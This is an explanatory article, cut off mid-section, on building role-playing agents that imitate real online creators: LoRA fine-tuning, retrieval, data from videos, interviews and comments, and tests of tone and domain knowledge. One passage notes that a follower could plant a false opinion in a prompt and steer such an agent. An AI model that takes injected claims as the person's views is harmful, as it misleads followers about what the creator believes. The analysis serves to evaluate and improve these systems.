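# Role-playing agents built from a real person's public content: construction and tests of tone and domain knowledge

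## What it means to imitate a real, named person

A role-playing agent is a language model set up to converse in the first person as someone else, such as a fictional wizard, a Roman general or a typical accountant. A narrower and harder case is an agent that speaks as one real, named and usually living person, called the target person, and draws on what that person has already made public in videos, interviews, posts and replies to comments. Many target persons are creators, people who publish expert content to followers online (marketers call them key opinion leaders). A creator with tens of thousands of followers cannot answer them all, but an agent can answer at any hour. The standard for such an agent is fidelity, which is how closely its replies match what the target person says and how they say it.

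*MINDECHO* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates a system for imitating online experts by comparing how three agents playing the same skincare creator answer a question about protecting the skin barrier, the outer layer of skin that keeps moisture in and irritants out. GPT-3.5 gave four generic tips: use a mild cleanser, use a moisturiser with hyaluronic acid or glycerin, wear sunscreen daily, and avoid products with alcohol or fragrance. GPT-4 gave a longer answer and recommended a particular brand of cream, but in the voice of a helpful assistant. The MindEcho agent, trained on the creator's material, opened with "Hello darling!" and ended with "Take care, and beauty will find you!" Its answer also included advice missing from the other two, including doubts about the fashionable routine of vitamin C in the morning and vitamin A at night, a preference for washing the face with plain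 water, and a warning about "pseudo-repair" products that cause dependency.

Such a reply has to match the target person's tone and domain knowledge. Tone is how the person speaks, including their wording, catchphrases, sentence shape, warmth and humour. Domain knowledge is what the person knows and believes in their field, including opinions that differ from the common view. "Darling" is an example of tone, and the plain water is an example of domain knowledge. The sign-off is weaker evidence that the reply imitates this particular person, because Xu and colleagues describe it as a common saying among creators. They also picked the example themselves and print no answer by the real creator for comparison, so it shows what the system is meant to do but gives little evidence of how often it succeeds.

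### How a model comes to answer as someone

A language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, which take their values from training on a very large body of text. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software picks one, appends it and repeats. If x is the text supplied at the start, the prompt, then the probability of a reply y made of the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on is

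P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The weights determine each factor, so a builder who wants the output to resemble one person can change the prompt, the weights, or both.

Prompting takes fewer resources than the other method. The prompt usually opens with a profile, a short description of the target person. In *From Persona to Personalization*, a survey of role-playing agents, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) distinguish such descriptions from demonstrations, which are samples of the person's dialogue or behaviour for the model to follow. Models can pick up a pattern from demonstrations without changing their weights. But prompts have a limited length, every extra passage requires more computation, and a busy creator's output runs to hundreds of videos.

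Fine-tuning changes the weights. The builder continues the model's training on a much smaller set of examples, here questions paired with replies in one person's words, and the weights shift until replies of that sort become more probable. Full fine-tuning produces a complete new copy of the model for every person imitated. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a way round this. Their method, low-rank adaptation, freezes each original matrix of weights W₀ and learns only a correction to it:

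W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is very small. For a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix and r = 4, the correction contains 98,304 numbers instead of about 151 million. On GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights, the file stored for each customised version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions would need about 354 gigabytes, including the shared model, while a hundred full copies would need 35 terabytes. A company serving many creators could therefore keep one model and swap in a small add-on for whichever creator a follower wants to talk to.

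Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged and selects relevant passages to put in the prompt. It relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from text so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The builder cuts the creator's transcripts into passages and stores an embedding for each. When a user asks a question, the software computes its embedding q and finds the passages whose embeddings p are closest to it, commonly using the cosine of the angle between them, q·p / (|q||p|), which equals 1 when the two point in the same direction. The software then adds the best matches to the prompt with the question. A question about the skin barrier can retrieve a passage about over-washing even if the two share few words. A new video also becomes available as soon as someone adds it to the store, with no further training. MindEcho combined retrieval with a separately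 fine-tuned model for each creator.

### Groups, characters and individuals

In their survey, Chen and colleagues sort the personas that agents play into three kinds. A demographic persona represents a group, and a prompt as short as "You are a mathematician" is enough to produce it because the model has learned the stereotype from its training text. A character persona is an established figure with a widely known story. They include celebrities and historical figures in this kind, along with fictional characters such as Hermione Granger. An individualized persona is built from one person's own data and updated as more data comes in. One agent can combine all three. An agent playing Socrates as a private philosophy tutor has the demographic persona of an ancient Greek philosopher, the character persona of Socrates and, after some weeks with one pupil, an individualized persona shaped by that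 pupil.

A creator doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Fame suggests the character group, but a model's training data may contain very little about someone known mainly to the viewers of one video platform. The survey lists a dataset of 351 live-streamers on the Chinese platform Douyin under individualized personas. A builder mainly needs to know how well the training data covers the person, and follower counts are a poor guide to that.

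The individualized group also mixes two purposes. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) separates personalized agents, which are tools adapted to their user, from personal agents, which replicate someone's voice, reasoning and identity in conversation. A creator's agent is personal in this sense, although its users are the creator's followers. Other writers speak of clones or digital twins. The kind of agent affects what its builders have to prove. In the terms of *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), a generic agent represents nobody in particular and a persona agent represents a type, while calling an agent a digital twin is a stronger claim, that it represents a particular individual.

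### Real people and fictional characters

Early systems mostly played established characters. *Character-LLM* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained a separate model for each of nine figures, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Lord Voldemort, and *RoleLLM* (2023) assembled 168,093 samples for 100 roles. Success with such figures may depend a good deal on what the model memorized about them in training. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (Peng and Chen, 2026) replaced the character's name in the prompt with a placeholder and restored it before scoring. On a five-point scale of consistency with the character, GPT-4o's average fell from 2.88 to 2.79, Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 3.25 to 3.23, which was within chance variation, and Llama 3.1 405B's did not drop. These effects are small, and the models are older. But the prompts kept other names, so a model could still identify a character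 whose friends include Ron and Hermione. The experiment therefore probably understates how much fame helps.

That help largely disappears with a little-known person. When Xu and colleagues gave six models only a creator's profile and asked them multiple-choice questions about the creator's domain knowledge, the models scored between 29.8 and 31.4 percent, where guessing would give 25. *InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on heavily interviewed public figures, and the model answered 85.9 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly when given only the person's name. The gap is very wide, but it is not an exact measure of the effect of fame, because the two tests use different questions, different models and, in part, different numbers of answer options.

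The hardest views to reproduce are counter-intuitive opinions, those that differ from what the model would answer by itself. MindEcho's example is a health creator who believes that skipping breakfast is a good way to stay healthy. Without the creator's own material, a model will tend to supply mainstream advice, and the agent then contradicts the person it speaks for. (Whether the advice is sound is a separate matter. A faithful agent repeats it either way.)

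A real person also keeps changing. Hermione Granger's opinions are fixed by the books, but a skincare creator may try a new ingredient and reverse last year's advice. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, describes an observed identity through six components: the generating machinery, dispositions, memory, the way experience alters the person, the present context, and outside events with lasting consequences. A builder can copy dispositions and memory as they stood on some date, because they are states, but the way experience alters someone is a process and much harder to copy. Brunet concludes that over long periods an agent should match the range of replies the person might plausibly give in each situation, rather than one exact course of replies. The best clone would drift away from the original as the original would have drifted from their earlier self. The argument is conceptual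 and comes with proposals for experiments, but it exposes a practical weakness of agents built from a fixed archive, which can imitate the person only as they were when the archive ends.

The same continuing record lets researchers check an agent against what the person really said. They keep some content, called held-out data, out of both training and retrieval and use it only for testing. Li and colleagues collected 671,424 question-and-answer pairs from interviews with 1,000 public figures. They built the agents from the oldest 80 percent of each figure's transcripts and tested them on the newest 20 percent. A fictional character has no such record of answers to new questions. Chen and colleagues observe that the reference answers in character tests typically come from another advanced language model.

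A follower in mid-conversation is less able than a researcher to judge a doubtful reply. In *From Role to Person*, Andersson and Elmqvist (2026) consider "twin agents" that stand in for absent colleagues at work, and they list three possible causes when somebody doubts a reply. The agent's picture of the person may be incomplete, the doubter may not know the person's view, or the model may have invented something. The doubter cannot tell which from the reply alone. Their argument comes from design discussions, and they have not yet tested it with users. It also applies less strictly to creators, because a determined follower can search the videos, whereas a colleague's opinions are often not written down.

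Finally, the target person can object. Xu and colleagues contacted their 30 creators, obtained permission and paid for the research use of the data. Andersson and Elmqvist want a stricter limit on the agent itself. By their definition, it represents a person but must never impersonate them or commit actions on their behalf. This limit is in tension with the goal of fidelity, because a closer likeness makes the agent easier to mistake for the person.

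### Sounding human, being like someone, and pleasing their audience

Brunet points out that human-likeness and likeness to a target person are logically independent. Likeness to a person includes both tone (sounding like them) and domain knowledge (knowing what they know), and an agent that imitates a creator also has to satisfy the creator's followers. Evidence that an agent meets one of these four criteria is often weak evidence that it meets another.

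Models have been good at sounding human for some time, but resembling a particular person is harder. Wellyanto and colleagues describe experiments by Jones and Bergen in which judges took GPT-4.5, given a persona prompt, for the human in 73 percent of games. An invented personality is enough for that. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite a set of 19 studies of digital twins, each built from more than 500 survey answers by one participant. The twins' responses correlated only weakly with those of the participants they represented (r = 0.20, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The twins answered questionnaires and did not chat, so the figure concerns attitudes and behaviour more than tone, but it does show that having extensive data about a person does not guarantee a close resemblance.

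Many tests check only tone, perhaps because it is easy to measure. According to *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), role-play benchmarks mostly check whether text "sounds like" the character. *Back in Style* (2026) measures style with eight engineered features and a fingerprint of short sequences of text characters, but acknowledges that these measures do not capture whether the content is appropriate. An agent could score well on them while recommending a skincare routine that the creator has spent years attacking. The same paper notes that models trained as assistants tend to drift back to an assistant's voice over a long conversation.

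An agent can match a person's tone and still know too little or too much. The six models that scored about 30 percent on knowledge when given only a profile scored between 50 and 62 percent on tone. The test may account for part of that difference, because a wrong multiple-choice option is easier to spot when it is written in the wrong style than when it states a plausible wrong opinion. However, Li and colleagues found a similar gap when they fine-tuned an open model on interviews. The model captured the speakers' style, but its replies were less consistent with the facts than when interview material was put in the prompt. An agent should also lack knowledge that the person lacks. Shao and colleagues use the term "character hallucination" for failures to do this, as when an agent playing an ancient Roman writes computer code. A skincare creator's agent that confidently explains contract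 law has the same fault.

Audience satisfaction is the most tempting substitute for fidelity, because businesses would pay for it. MindEcho tested it with simulated fans, which are language models that play followers and converse with the agent, and with a judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's replies. Of its six scores, only character authenticity directly measures whether the agent resembles the creator; others cover friendliness, emotional resonance or the wish to keep talking. On a scale from 1 to 3, GPT-4o with retrieval matched the larger MindEcho agent on attractiveness to new fans (2.35 against 2.34) and scored lower on authenticity (2.32 against 2.42). These gaps are small and come from one judge model. Still, scoring friendliness creates an incentive to be unfaithful, because the agent of a brusque creator could raise its score by being nicer than the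 creator is.

Another question is which version of the person the agent should resemble. Xu and colleagues concede that creators often maintain an online persona, so the study's data differs to some extent from data on people as they really are. The warmth of "Hello darling!" may be a professional habit that the creator drops off camera. An agent built from public content can learn only the persona, which may be exactly what a follower with a question about skin wants. Brunet treats likeness as relative to the observer and the test conditions, with a stranger, a colleague and a spouse as different measuring instruments. A long-standing fan and the creator's spouse could therefore disagree about whether the same reply resembles the creator and both be right.

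## Turning recordings and comments into training data

Fine-tuning needs examples in which somebody asks a question and the target person replies, but most creators leave behind hours of video in which they talk alone to a camera. A builder can have a model invent the missing conversations, or can find real ones in sources such as interviews and comment threads. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 invent the conversations for MindEcho in 2024. Two data sets from 2026 use real exchanges.

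### From video to English text

MindEcho's 30 creators each work in a different field, including skincare, nutrition, car reviews, cross-border law, sailing and milk tea development. With their permission, Xu and colleagues collected 300 videos from each creator, 9,000 in all, and the comments on them.

They transcribed the audio with a fast version of Whisper, a speech-recognition model. Another program read the subtitles off the video frames, and GPT-4 used them to correct the transcripts. This correction matters most for domain knowledge, because one misheard ingredient or dose can make good advice wrong. It may matter less for the speaker's manner. In *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution*, Aggazzotti and Smith (2025) found that software identified speakers at least as well from error-ridden automatic transcripts as from human ones, possibly because the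 errors reflect how a person talks. A follower wouldn't recognise a creator from those errors, though.

GPT-4 then searched the text for personal data and replaced names, nicknames, online handles and addresses with neutral identifiers. The team also removed everything containing a product promotion, to avoid disputes. Neither filter caught everything. One of the two creator profiles printed in the paper still names the creator's daughter. MindEcho's answer about the skin barrier recommends the same skincare brand in three of its five points and credits one cream with a named soothing technology. GPT-4 also recommended that cream when given the creator's transcripts, so the praise probably came from the videos. It may be sincere, but it reads like advertising. Removing promotions also affects fidelity, since recommending products is a large part of what many creators do.

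Finally, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4 to translate all the data into English so that it would suit most models. Their own agents hardly needed the translation, because they were fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen2 models, which handle Chinese well.

For each creator, three to five fans who had followed them for over a year jointly wrote a first-person profile of up to 3,000 tokens, covering background, personality and speaking style. The profile of a cook includes some useful specifics: the cook cares little about authenticity, explains the reason for each step, opens with a recent story and admits to failed dishes. Much of the rest would fit almost any popular creator, and both printed profiles mention sincerity and a love of life. Devoted fans know the creator well, but they are unlikely to dwell on faults. Such profiles also contain few specific opinions, which helps explain why models given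 only a profile did little better than guessing on domain knowledge.

### How cleaning and translation change tone

The creators mostly spoke Chinese, so GPT-4 chose the wording of the English catchphrases in MindEcho's training data. "Hello darling!" presumably translates a Chinese greeting that Xu and colleagues do not print. "Morning C night A", in the same answer, looks like a word-for-word translation of skincare slang. Such wording is common in machine translation. *Lost in Literalism* (2025) reports substantial "translationese", unnatural phrasing typical of translated text, in over 40 percent of GPT-4's translations.

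Translation can also make a person sound blander. In *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025) trained models to score text for politeness, intimacy or formality from 0 to 1, using ratings by native speakers of each language. They correlated each original's score with its translation's. A correlation of 1 would mean the translations kept the originals' relative differences in style. For translation into English, a plain prompt gave correlations of 0.61 for politeness and 0.64 for intimacy. Telling the translating model to preserve the style did not help (0.60 and 0.62). Showing it suitable examples by native English writers raised the correlations to 0.70 and 0.66.

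The translations also clustered around neutral. Politeness scores for English messages translated into Chinese had a standard deviation of 0.13, against 0.20 for messages by native Chinese writers. MindEcho translates from Chinese into English, and style generally survived less well in Chinese than in English, so the figure doesn't apply directly. But if translation into English has the same effect, brusque and gushing creators will both sound more neutral, and the agents built from them will sound more alike than the creators do. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a multilingual safety filter, describes translation turning terse or slangy requests into polished sentences. Its developers make the model name the register, tone and voice of the original before translating. This precaution takes little effort, although they describe the problem from experience and do not measure it.

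Some tone survives translation. Xu and colleagues counted new internet slang in 100 replies from each of several agents. GPT-4 used it twice with only a profile and 46 times when also given retrieved transcripts, so the translated text still contained slang to copy.

Hesitations and false starts are easier to lose, because speech recognition often drops them before anyone edits the text. For *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026), Züfle, Teleki and colleagues had 18 people rate the emotions in 80 passages from recorded phone calls. Some raters heard the audio, some read a verbatim transcript, and some read a transcript without the "uh"s and restarts. On a scale from 0 to 5, cleaning the transcript raised perceived fear by 0.21 and sadness by 0.29. But a different method of sorting the raters' words found fewer negative labels on the clean transcripts (34 percent) than on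 the verbatim ones (39 percent), so it is uncertain whether cleaning makes speakers seem more or less negative. The clearer result is that cleaning removed some ambiguity, since readers agreed about the speaker's mood 67 percent of the time with clean transcripts and 61 percent with verbatim ones.

Züfle and colleagues also found that when translation systems, including GPT-5.2, failed to preserve a hesitation, they usually left it out. A creator who thinks aloud in Chinese may therefore seem to speak in finished sentences in the English translation. A presenter who reads from a script loses less. Tests are unlikely to reveal the loss in either case, because builders tend to clean and translate the reference text along with the training text. For example, MindEcho's multiple-choice questions come from the same translated transcripts as its training data.

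### Conversations that GPT-4 invented

For each video, GPT-4 received the creator's profile and the transcript and had to list ten "meta-opinions", which are personal, preferably niche, opinions about the creator's field. It then wrote a fan's question and the creator's reply for each. Replies had to stay close to the transcript's wording, or at least match the creator's style, and questions could not be about politics or private life. For example, if a cook remarks in a video that peeling ginger wastes flavour, GPT-4 could list that as an opinion, write a fan's question about whether to peel ginger, and answer in the cook's own words. Ten opinions per video come to 3,000 per creator and 90,000 in all.

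Staying close to the transcript helps preserve both tone and domain knowledge, but GPT-4 still determines which remarks count as opinions, how firmly the creator holds them and what a fan would ask. Requiring a fixed number of opinions also distorts the data. If a video about exploring a city contains only two real opinions, GPT-4 has to produce eight more, so a passing remark can become a conviction. GPT-4 also writes each question from its answer, which makes the two fit together unnaturally well. Real followers may ask vague questions, or ask about things the creator has never discussed.

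A monologue also gives little evidence of how the creator would ask a question back, admit ignorance or tease someone. GPT-4 fills these gaps with its own default style of a friendly online expert, and a model trained on the dialogues learns that style along with the creator's words. Xu and colleagues report no human check of how well the dialogues match the creators. They collected 50 real question-and-reply pairs per creator from comment sections, but used them only for testing. They used the other comments mainly to build profiles of simulated fans.

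Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Video2Roleplay*, used invented dialogue on a larger scale, with about 700,000 dialogues for 60,000 videos. They divided each video into 64 segments and had a model describe one frame from each. A model then combined the descriptions into a summary and wrote questions and answers from it, with real social-media comments as examples. They removed answers that began with phrases such as "As an AI language model". They also gave the agent the video frames, which show gestures, expressions and surroundings that a transcript omits. But frame descriptions give the model less of the person's own wording than a transcript would.

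### The filter for counter-intuitive opinions

To find a creator's counter-intuitive opinions, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the ten dialogues from a video and told it to answer each fan's question from its own knowledge. GPT-4 dropped every question-answer pair where its answer matched the creator's, and the remaining pairs counted as counter-intuitive. The researchers added these to the training data with the opinion placed before the fan's question, so that the trained model would rely on supplied text over its own views.

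The prompt also set a quota: GPT-4 had to remove at least one and at most five of the ten pairs. If m pairs match GPT-4's own answers, the number it keeps is

k = 10 − min(5, max(1, m))

| Pairs that match GPT-4's own answers (m) | Pairs kept (k) | Matching pairs among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 8 | 5 | at least 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |

GPT-4 has to select five to nine of the ten pairs from each video as counter-intuitive. It must still select five if a nutritionist spends the whole video repeating standard advice, and discard one if every opinion in the video is unusual. Over 300 videos, this leaves 1,500 to 2,700 of a creator's 3,000 pairs, provided GPT-4 follows the instructions. The number of pairs kept therefore doesn't show how unconventional the creator is.

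The prompt also gives GPT-4 the creator's replies along with the fans' questions, so its supposedly independent answers may drift towards those replies, and the filter would then discard distinctive opinions. A safer procedure would give the model only the question, collect several answers, and compare them with the creator's reply in a separate step without a quota. It would also use the model that the builder intends to fine-tune, because GPT-4's answers in 2024 are only a rough guide to Qwen2's, and a newer model's may differ again.

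The ten examples in the paper suggest that the filter, or the selection from its output, was loose. One creator's view that pets relieve stress better than professional counselling would contradict most models' answers. But a fitness coach who prefers moderate exercise and proper recovery to intense daily training is giving ordinary advice, as is a food creator who considers late snacks acceptable if they are healthy and small. Xu and colleagues define counter-intuitive opinions in these examples as departures from the mainstream, but the filter compares opinions with GPT-4's answer. An opinion can differ from that answer in detail or emphasis and still be mainstream.

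### Answers given in interviews

Li and colleagues' InterviewSim corpus draws on 23,536 real interviews, totaling 11,464 hours. Each public figure has an average of 671 question-and-answer pairs, ranging from 28 to 4,259, and the average answer is about 85 words long.

Much of the work went into making sure that the right person was talking. GPT-4.1 first rejected recordings in which the figure was the host, shared the interview with others or was the only speaker. Human reviewers then checked about 32,000 records, sampling each at several points, and kept 73.5 percent. The reviewers' accuracy ranged from 83 to 98 percent, so a second team rechecked everything from those who scored below 92. GPT-4.1 also labelled the speaker of each turn, since a mistake in an interview can attribute the host's opinions to the guest. MindEcho's paper describes no speaker labelling, which a solo presenter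 hardly needs.

The same rules would exclude much of MindEcho's material, because they reject scripted monologues and tutorials. They also favour people whom journalists want to interview, and a creator with a modest following may have no interviews. The subject matter differs too, with life stories and careers accounting for 61.3 percent of the pairs and motivations and values for another 27.7 percent. An agent trained on such answers could learn how a skincare creator talks about her childhood but little about her views on sunscreen.

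GPT-4.1 edits even real answers before they become training data. It removes hesitations and repairs broken sentences, under instructions to keep the person's style. In a made-up example from Li and colleagues, the speaker begins, "well it was uh it was tough honestly". The version with speaker labels drops the "uh" but keeps "well" and "honestly". The finished pair has only "It was tough." Few listeners would miss the "uh", but for someone who often says "honestly", the edit removes a recognisable habit. Using the intermediate version would have preserved it with no extra work. The test answers are edited in the same way, so an agent's score doesn't drop when it leaves the word out.

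Splitting older interviews from newer ones prevents an agent from being tested on an interview it has already seen. The questions may still be familiar, because public figures tell the same stories for years, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that repeated topics may inflate the results.

### Replies to praise, questions and hostility

Comment threads show followers writing to a creator and getting answers, which is the situation the creator's agent will face. In *From Memory to Behavior*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected such exchanges for six finance influencers on CMoney Forum, Taiwan's largest online community of investors. The data set, which accompanies their agent-building method SIBPersona, covers January 2024 to September 2025 and averages 1,811 posts and 5,554 comment-and-reply pairs per influencer. Material from before 1 August 2025 is available for building the agents,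 and the test examples come from later. The text keeps its original Chinese and emojis.

| Data set | People | Who composed the replies | Pairs per person | Separation of test material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindEcho, by Xu and colleagues | 30 creators | GPT-4, from video transcripts | 3,000 before filtering | Multiple-choice questions use the same videos |
| InterviewSim, by Li and colleagues | 1,000 public figures | The person, with editing by GPT-4.1 | 671 on average | Newest 20 percent of interviews |
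| SIBPersona data, by Peng and colleagues | 6 finance influencers | The person | 5,554 on average | Pairs from 1 August 2025 onwards |

The replies are very short, averaging between 8 and 34 characters depending on the influencer. Most contain little domain knowledge, but they show how the person reacts. When one follower sneered that a post was mere hindsight, the influencer answered that he didn't have to read it, then. When another asked whether a certain stock was "totally trash", the influencer asked how it could be trash when it was selling so cheaply. An agent that had only a short profile told the same follower not to be angry and suggested that everyone keep the peace and make money together, which sounds like a polite assistant rather than the influencer. The replies also show how the influencer responds to praise. When a fan who had profited from a tip called the influencer a god,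 the influencer congratulated the fan and asked with a laugh which tip it was.

A tutorial contains no such moments, because nobody in it thanks or insults the presenter. MindEcho's invented dialogues probably lack them too, because every question leads to an opinion from the video.

Peng and colleagues use a model to turn these exchanges into notes that record the situation, the influencer's internal state and the resulting behaviour. One note might record that a fan praised the influencer, who felt supported and replied with a self-deprecating joke. Three raters who had worked with one of the influencers for years checked 50 notes against the original exchanges and, by majority vote, accepted 94 percent as reasonable. The internal states are still a model's guesses, because nobody asked the influencers how they had felt.

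Real replies also contain a lot of routine material. The tests drew on later exchanges, which a model scored by how much of the influencer's character they showed. For one influencer, 87 percent fell into the lowest band, and for four others between 53 and 60 percent did. A typical exchange in that band is about whether the influencer should buy a laptop. Other replies make sense only to the person who received them. One agent responded to "Thank you" by asking whether "that matter" had been taken care of, because one of its notes included a reply meant for a single follower. The team found the note and deleted it. Removing followers' names from the data protects their privacy but makes such references harder to spot in advance.

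The method requires a creator who often replies to comments. Peng and colleagues chose influencers with more than 500 usable exchanges before the cut-off date and more than 120 after it, which would exclude someone who posts videos but rarely replies. Comment-and-reply pairs also leave out every comment the influencer ignored, so an agent built from them can learn how the person answers insults but has no examples of insults the person ignored.

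## Fine-tuning a model on one person's words

Each example used for fine-tuning consists of the conversation so far, x, and the target person's reply, y. *Small Is Enough* (2026), a paper on rewriting AI-edited text in a user's own style, sets out the usual objective for training one low-rank add-on, or adapter, per person. Training searches for the adapter weights φ that make this loss as small as possible:

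L(φ) = −(1/|y|) × Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the t-th token of the reply, |y| is the number of tokens in the reply, and Σₜ sums over them. The probability p comes from the model with its original weights frozen and the adapter φ added. Adding the logarithms of the token probabilities gives the logarithm of the whole reply's probability, so a smaller loss means a more probable reply.

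Suppose a skincare creator's reply begins "Hello darling" and, before fine-tuning, the model gives "darling" a probability of 0.01 after "Hello". That token adds −log 0.01, or about 4.6, to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the token adds only about 0.7. The training software computes how each adapter weight affects the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this over thousands of examples.

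The model uses the conversation x to make its predictions, but the sum includes only the reply's tokens, so the adapter learns to write the creator's replies and not the fans' questions. Every token of the reply counts equally. "Darling" may appear in hundreds of replies and push the weights the same way each time, while the creator's opinion of one preservative may appear once. A fluent reply with the wrong dose is penalized only on the tokens that state the dose. Fine-tuning should therefore teach tone more easily than domain knowledge, although the experimental results are less clear-cut.

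### Opinions placed before the question

MindEcho's training examples normally pair a fan's question, x, with the creator's reply, y. Xu and colleagues also used the counter-intuitive pairs in a second form, which puts the opinion before the question.

Suppose a fan asks the health creator whether breakfast matters, and the reply recommends skipping it. In the ordinary form, the model can lower its loss only by changing what its weights predict about breakfast. In the second form, the prompt contains the creator's view, so the model can also lower its loss by relying on that. Over many such examples, it should learn to follow a supplied opinion in general, even when its weights would predict a different one. When the agent is in use, a retrieved passage takes the place of the opinion in the prompt.

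In training, the supplied text is a short opinion that always answers the question, but in use it is a 500-token piece of transcript in which the answer may be hard to find or missing. Xu and colleagues did not train a model without these extra examples, so the examples' effect is unknown. Relying on supplied opinions could also be a weakness. A follower who writes "You've always said sunscreen is pointless" before asking a question is supplying an opinion too, and this training doesn't teach the model to check where an opinion came from.

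Fine-tuning as a whole raised the 14-billion-weight Qwen2 model's scores on MindEcho's knowledge and tone questions by about 29 points each. With only a profile, the model scored 30.6 percent on knowledge and 49.9 percent on tone. After fine-tuning, still without retrieval, it scored 59.9 and 78.9 percent. But the questions came from the same videos as the training dialogues, and the model only had to pick the right answer from four.

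### One model per person or one for everyone

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each creator to keep one creator's knowledge out of another's answers. With a shared model, the skincare creator's agent might repeat the nutritionist's opinions as her own. They did not train a shared model to test whether this happens.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, on interviews with public figures. They trained a separate adapter for each of 100 figures, making three passes over an average of about 1,375 question-and-answer pairs per figure. They also trained a single adapter on 530,625 pairs from all 1,000 figures, in one pass. For comparison, they gave the unmodified model either just the person's name or the name and 100 pairs from the interviews.

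They scored the results in four ways. A judge model rated from 1 to 5 how well each reply matched the content of the person's real answer. It also marked replies that contradicted a summary of facts from the person's newest interviews. For personality, it rated the real answers and the agent's answers as low, neutral or high on five traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. The similarity is 1 − D/10, where D is the total number of steps by which the two sets of ratings differ. The fourth score is accuracy on multiple-choice questions about facts from the interviews.

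| Qwen3-8B with | Content (1–5) | Contradictions | Personality similarity | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 2.67 | 14.7% | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| 100 examples in the prompt | 2.73 | 13.8% | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| One adapter per person | 2.44 | 16.6% | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| One adapter for all 1,000 | 2.33 | 18.2% | 61.4% | 76.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning captures how a person communicates but not what they know. The evidence that it captures communication style is modest. The three-point gain in personality similarity means the agents came closer by about a third of a step on one trait, on average. The real people's older and newer interviews agreed at 89.4 percent, so there was room for a larger gain. The measure is also too coarse to register a catchphrase. The conclusion that fine-tuning doesn't capture knowledge fits the free replies but not the multiple-choice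 questions, where the separate adapters did best.

The shared adapter did worst on everything except multiple choice. Interference between people is a likely cause, but the shared adapter was also trained on each example once instead of three times, and only a name distinguished each of the thousand people. More training, or more information about the person in the prompt, might improve a shared model's results.

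Some designs fall between the two. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) trains a set of shared adapter weights on many users, then learns only a short list of numbers for each new user. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) uses a second network to produce each user's adapter without a separate training run. Both designs are for personalised assistants. They might suit a platform with many creators who have each published little, but a short list of numbers seems unlikely to hold the opinions from 300 videos.

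A private adapter can also overfit to one person's style. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) trained one adapter per user for five passes and found that the model no longer responded to instructions that conflicted with the user's past style. A creator's agent with this fault might keep joking with a follower who describes a severe skin reaction, even if it was prompted to be serious.

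### Better recognition, more contradictions

The separate adapters did better than a prompt with 100 examples on multiple-choice questions about a person. It seems odd, then, that their free replies contradicted the record more often.

The adapters learned from nearly 14 times as many pairs as the prompt contained, which explains some of their gain in multiple-choice accuracy. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 1,000 examples in the prompt instead of 100, its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 87.3 to 89.3 percent. But it also produced fewer contradictions, according to all three judge models, so extra material can't explain why the adapters produced more.

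A likelier reason is that recognising a fact is easier than producing it. Suppose a fine-tuned model assigns a probability of 20 percent to the person's real home town and 4 percent to each of 20 other towns. In a multiple-choice question that offers the real town and three of the others, the real town is five times as likely as any other option. In a free reply, if words are sampled according to their probabilities, the model will name a wrong town four times out of five. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites supporting research, which suggests that a model's main difficulty with facts is recalling them rather than storing them.

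The style of the replies matters too. A vague reply rarely contradicts anything, and the judge counted it as neutral. People in interviews answer with names, dates and anecdotes, so a model trained on interviews may learn to supply such details whether or not it has the right ones. For *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on people's private messages and had acquaintances of those people chat with the models. One model, with no retrieved memories, said that its first expensive purchase had been a 4K camera and that it used to photograph friends. The tester didn't remember the person being into photography but still took the model for the person because the style was right.

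Fine-tuning can also make a model forget facts it already knew. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained small models on 8,000 facts they already knew and 8,000 they didn't, then tested them on other known facts. Accuracy on the test reached 93 percent while the models were learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as they learned the new facts. Without the new facts in training, accuracy stayed high. Similarity between names caused most of the forgetting. New facts about invented places with realistic names made the models forget facts about real ones, but a million new facts about random strings of characters caused almost no forgetting.

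New facts about a person probably interfere most with facts the model has already learned about that person, which would hurt agents of celebrities. An agent of a little-known creator is more likely to lose general knowledge of the field, such as what an ingredient does. However, forgetting can't fully explain Li and colleagues' result, because it should also have lowered the multiple-choice scores.

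Kaplan and colleagues tested two remedies. In self-distillation, they first trained the model briefly on known facts and saved a copy. They then continued training with an added penalty whenever the model's predictions moved away from the copy's:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × distance from the saved copy's predictions

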